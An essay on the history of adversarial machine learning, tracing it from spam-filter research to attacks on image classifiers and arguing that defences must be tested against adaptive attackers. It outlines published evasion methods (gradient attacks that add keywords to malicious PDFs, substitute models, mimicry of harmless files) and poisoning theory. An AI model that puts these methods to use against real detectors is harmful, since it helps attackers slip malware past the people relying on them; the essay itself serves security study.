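A research community was clearly working on adversarial machine learning before anyone fooled a deep network. Biggio and Roli say the primary misconception about the field is that it began in 2014. They date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published their game between filter and spammer. Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters followed soon after, and in 2006 Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems in general. A major machine-learning conference held a workshop on the subject in 2007, and a yearly workshop on artificial intelligence and security had its tenth meeting in 2017.

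Biggio and Roli also claim that researchers who studied deep networks rediscovered what this community already knew. For example, an attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can train a substitute, fool that, and use the same altered items against the original. Biggio, Roli and colleagues published this method in 2013, and others later used it to break a defence for deep networks. Biggio and Roli compare "adversarial training", in which a network learns from altered images, with the filter that Dalvi and colleagues designed in 2004 to account for altered messages.

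Biggio and Roli wrote much of the earlier work, so they have a stake in dating the field's start early. The reference lists of three early papers offer an independent check.

| Paper | What it attacked | Works cited | Earlier research on attacking spam filters or other security systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues (2013) | Image classifiers | 13 | None |
| Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) | Image classifiers | 19 | None |
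| Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) | A digit classifier and malware detectors | 26 | Dalvi, Lowd and Meek, Barreno, Nelson and others |

The paper in the last row, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), came directly out of the research on spam. Blaine Nelson, who had helped poison SpamBayes in 2008, was one of its authors. Lowd and Meek had shown how to beat linear filters, and the new paper extended the attack to classifiers that combine features in more complicated ways. If g(x) is the classifier's score for a malicious file, the attacker looks for a version x that will

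minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original file, d measures how much the attacker has changed it, and d_max is the most he is willing to change it. He follows the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, while this attacker uses the full d_max to make the classifier as wrong as possible.

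Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF documents, which the detectors judged by counting about 100 structural keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removing them might break the file. With the detector set to block 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The attack added the keyword with the strongest weight until its count reached a limit, then moved on to the next. Promoters had done much the same to search engines by repeating a query word up to the limit. An attacker who had trained a substitute detector on only 100 files did almost as well as one who knew everything about the real detector.

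"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" altered a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier labeled it a 7. It attacked nonlinear classifiers only in its PDF tests, though Biggio and Roli later wrote that it contained the first adversarial examples made from handwritten digits against nonlinear classifiers.

The reference lists suggest that two groups made similar discoveries independently. A missing citation does not prove that an author had never heard of the earlier work, but the groups' different motives also point to independence. Biggio and Roli, citing a talk by Goodfellow, report that Szegedy and colleagues were trying to see what a network had learned by finding the smallest change to an image that would make the network classify it differently. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, and were surprised when almost nothing did.

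The spam research therefore directly influenced the study of malware detectors but apparently had little influence on the first work with images. The two lines of research later came together. Gilmer and colleagues built on the classification by Barreno and colleagues, and agreed with Biggio and Roli that most papers on defending image classifiers were not closely connected to the older research. Rosenberg and colleagues credit both 2013 papers with formulating the search for adversarial examples mathematically.

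*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial examples. This is fair under the paper's definition of an adversarial example as a natural-looking input to a neural network that differs very little from a real one. Under the wider definition that Gilmer and colleagues use, the credit would have to go to someone earlier.

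### Candidates older than spam research

Credit for starting the field may not belong to anyone who worked on spam. In 2002 Matsumoto and colleagues showed that artificial fingers made of a soft, plastic-like material could fool fingerprint readers. Biggio and Roli mention this work but still date the field from 2004. That date is reasonable if the field covers only attacks on the learning part of a system, since a good copy of a finger would deceive almost any method of comparing prints. It is too late if the field includes every attack on automatic recognition.

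For poisoning, the theory is older still. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017) traces it to Leslie Valiant, who in 1985 considered what happens if an adversary who knows the learning method gets to choose each training example with some fixed probability. Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied the same kind of "malicious" error in 1993, and proved the limit on false training data that Barreno and colleagues later cited. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) writes their model as a mixture from which the learner receives its examples:

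(1 − η) × D + η × A

The adversary supplies a share η of the examples from any source A he chooses, and the rest are honest examples from a source D. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, A was the attacker's mail and η was about 1%.

Kearns and Li studied poisoning in theory and did not attack any particular system. The earliest practical poisoning attacks that Biggio and Roli know of date from 2006 to 2010 and include the one on SpamBayes. So the idea of poisoning did not originate in spam research, though spam research helped move it from theory to experiment. Theoretical work has also continued, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) still cites the 1993 paper.

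### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

The history of spam can hold lessons for later systems even if their designers never read about it. Drawing such a lesson requires a pattern from the contest over spam and a reason to expect it elsewhere. The most useful candidate is that a defence looks much better against old attacks than against an opponent who has studied the defence.

Biggio and Roli describe a reactive cycle and a proactive one. In the reactive cycle, the attacker studies the system and finds a way past it, and then the designer studies the attack and repairs the system. Image spam went through several rounds of this. In the proactive cycle, the designer works out likely attacks before releasing the system, simulates them, fixes what fails and repeats the process.

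Gilmer and colleagues explain why the order of moves matters. If an attacker's method does not depend on the defence, the defender can collect samples of the attacks and train on them. A test that uses only known attacks gives the defender this advantage, which the defender will not have against an attacker who adapts.

Such a test can be misleading. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a nonlinear classifier, with the most aggressive method they could think of. It worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the classifier's complexity made it hard to fool. According to Biggio and Roli, however, this attack was suited to linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov then joined Biggio and colleagues in developing the gradient attack, and used it the following year to show that nonlinear detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

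Even the gradient attack could make a classifier seem safer than it was. The basic version had little success against neural networks because their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, which left it no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewarded resemblance to known harmless files, much as a spammer copies the vocabulary of ordinary mail. This made the attack far more effective.

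Researchers who defended image classifiers ran into the same problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on altered digits and cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they made the test digits with the same one-step method they had used in training. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 later defences that proved weaker than reported when Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye examined them. If a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, the simulated attack was not searching well enough, because a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that language-model defences which had held up against fixed attacks often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

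Cryptographers had long assumed that an opponent knows the system, and Biggio and colleagues say that researchers adapted their methods from cryptography and security engineering, so these ideas may not have come from spam. But spam research measured how much the assumption matters for learned classifiers. For example, the simulated spammer of Dalvi and colleagues knew the weights of a naive Bayes filter and got every message past it by adding words.

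A harder objection is that mail providers have done well by reacting to attacks. Biggio and Roli acknowledge that reacting can sometimes be more practical and effective than trying to prevent every future attack, provided designers spot new attacks quickly, retrain often and have people check the results. This approach suits mail because one spam message does little harm and users report what gets through. Reacting is a much weaker defence when the first successful attack can cause serious damage, such as by making a self-driving car miss a stop sign.

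In such cases, improving the classifier may not be the best protection. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to cope with stop signs that have blown over or were never put up, so its other controls must keep it safe when the classifier fails. Companies often assume that a determined attacker can fool a learned malware detector, so they use it for tasks such as deciding which files an expert should examine first. Mail providers took a similar approach when they began checking senders' records and identities as well as the text of their messages.
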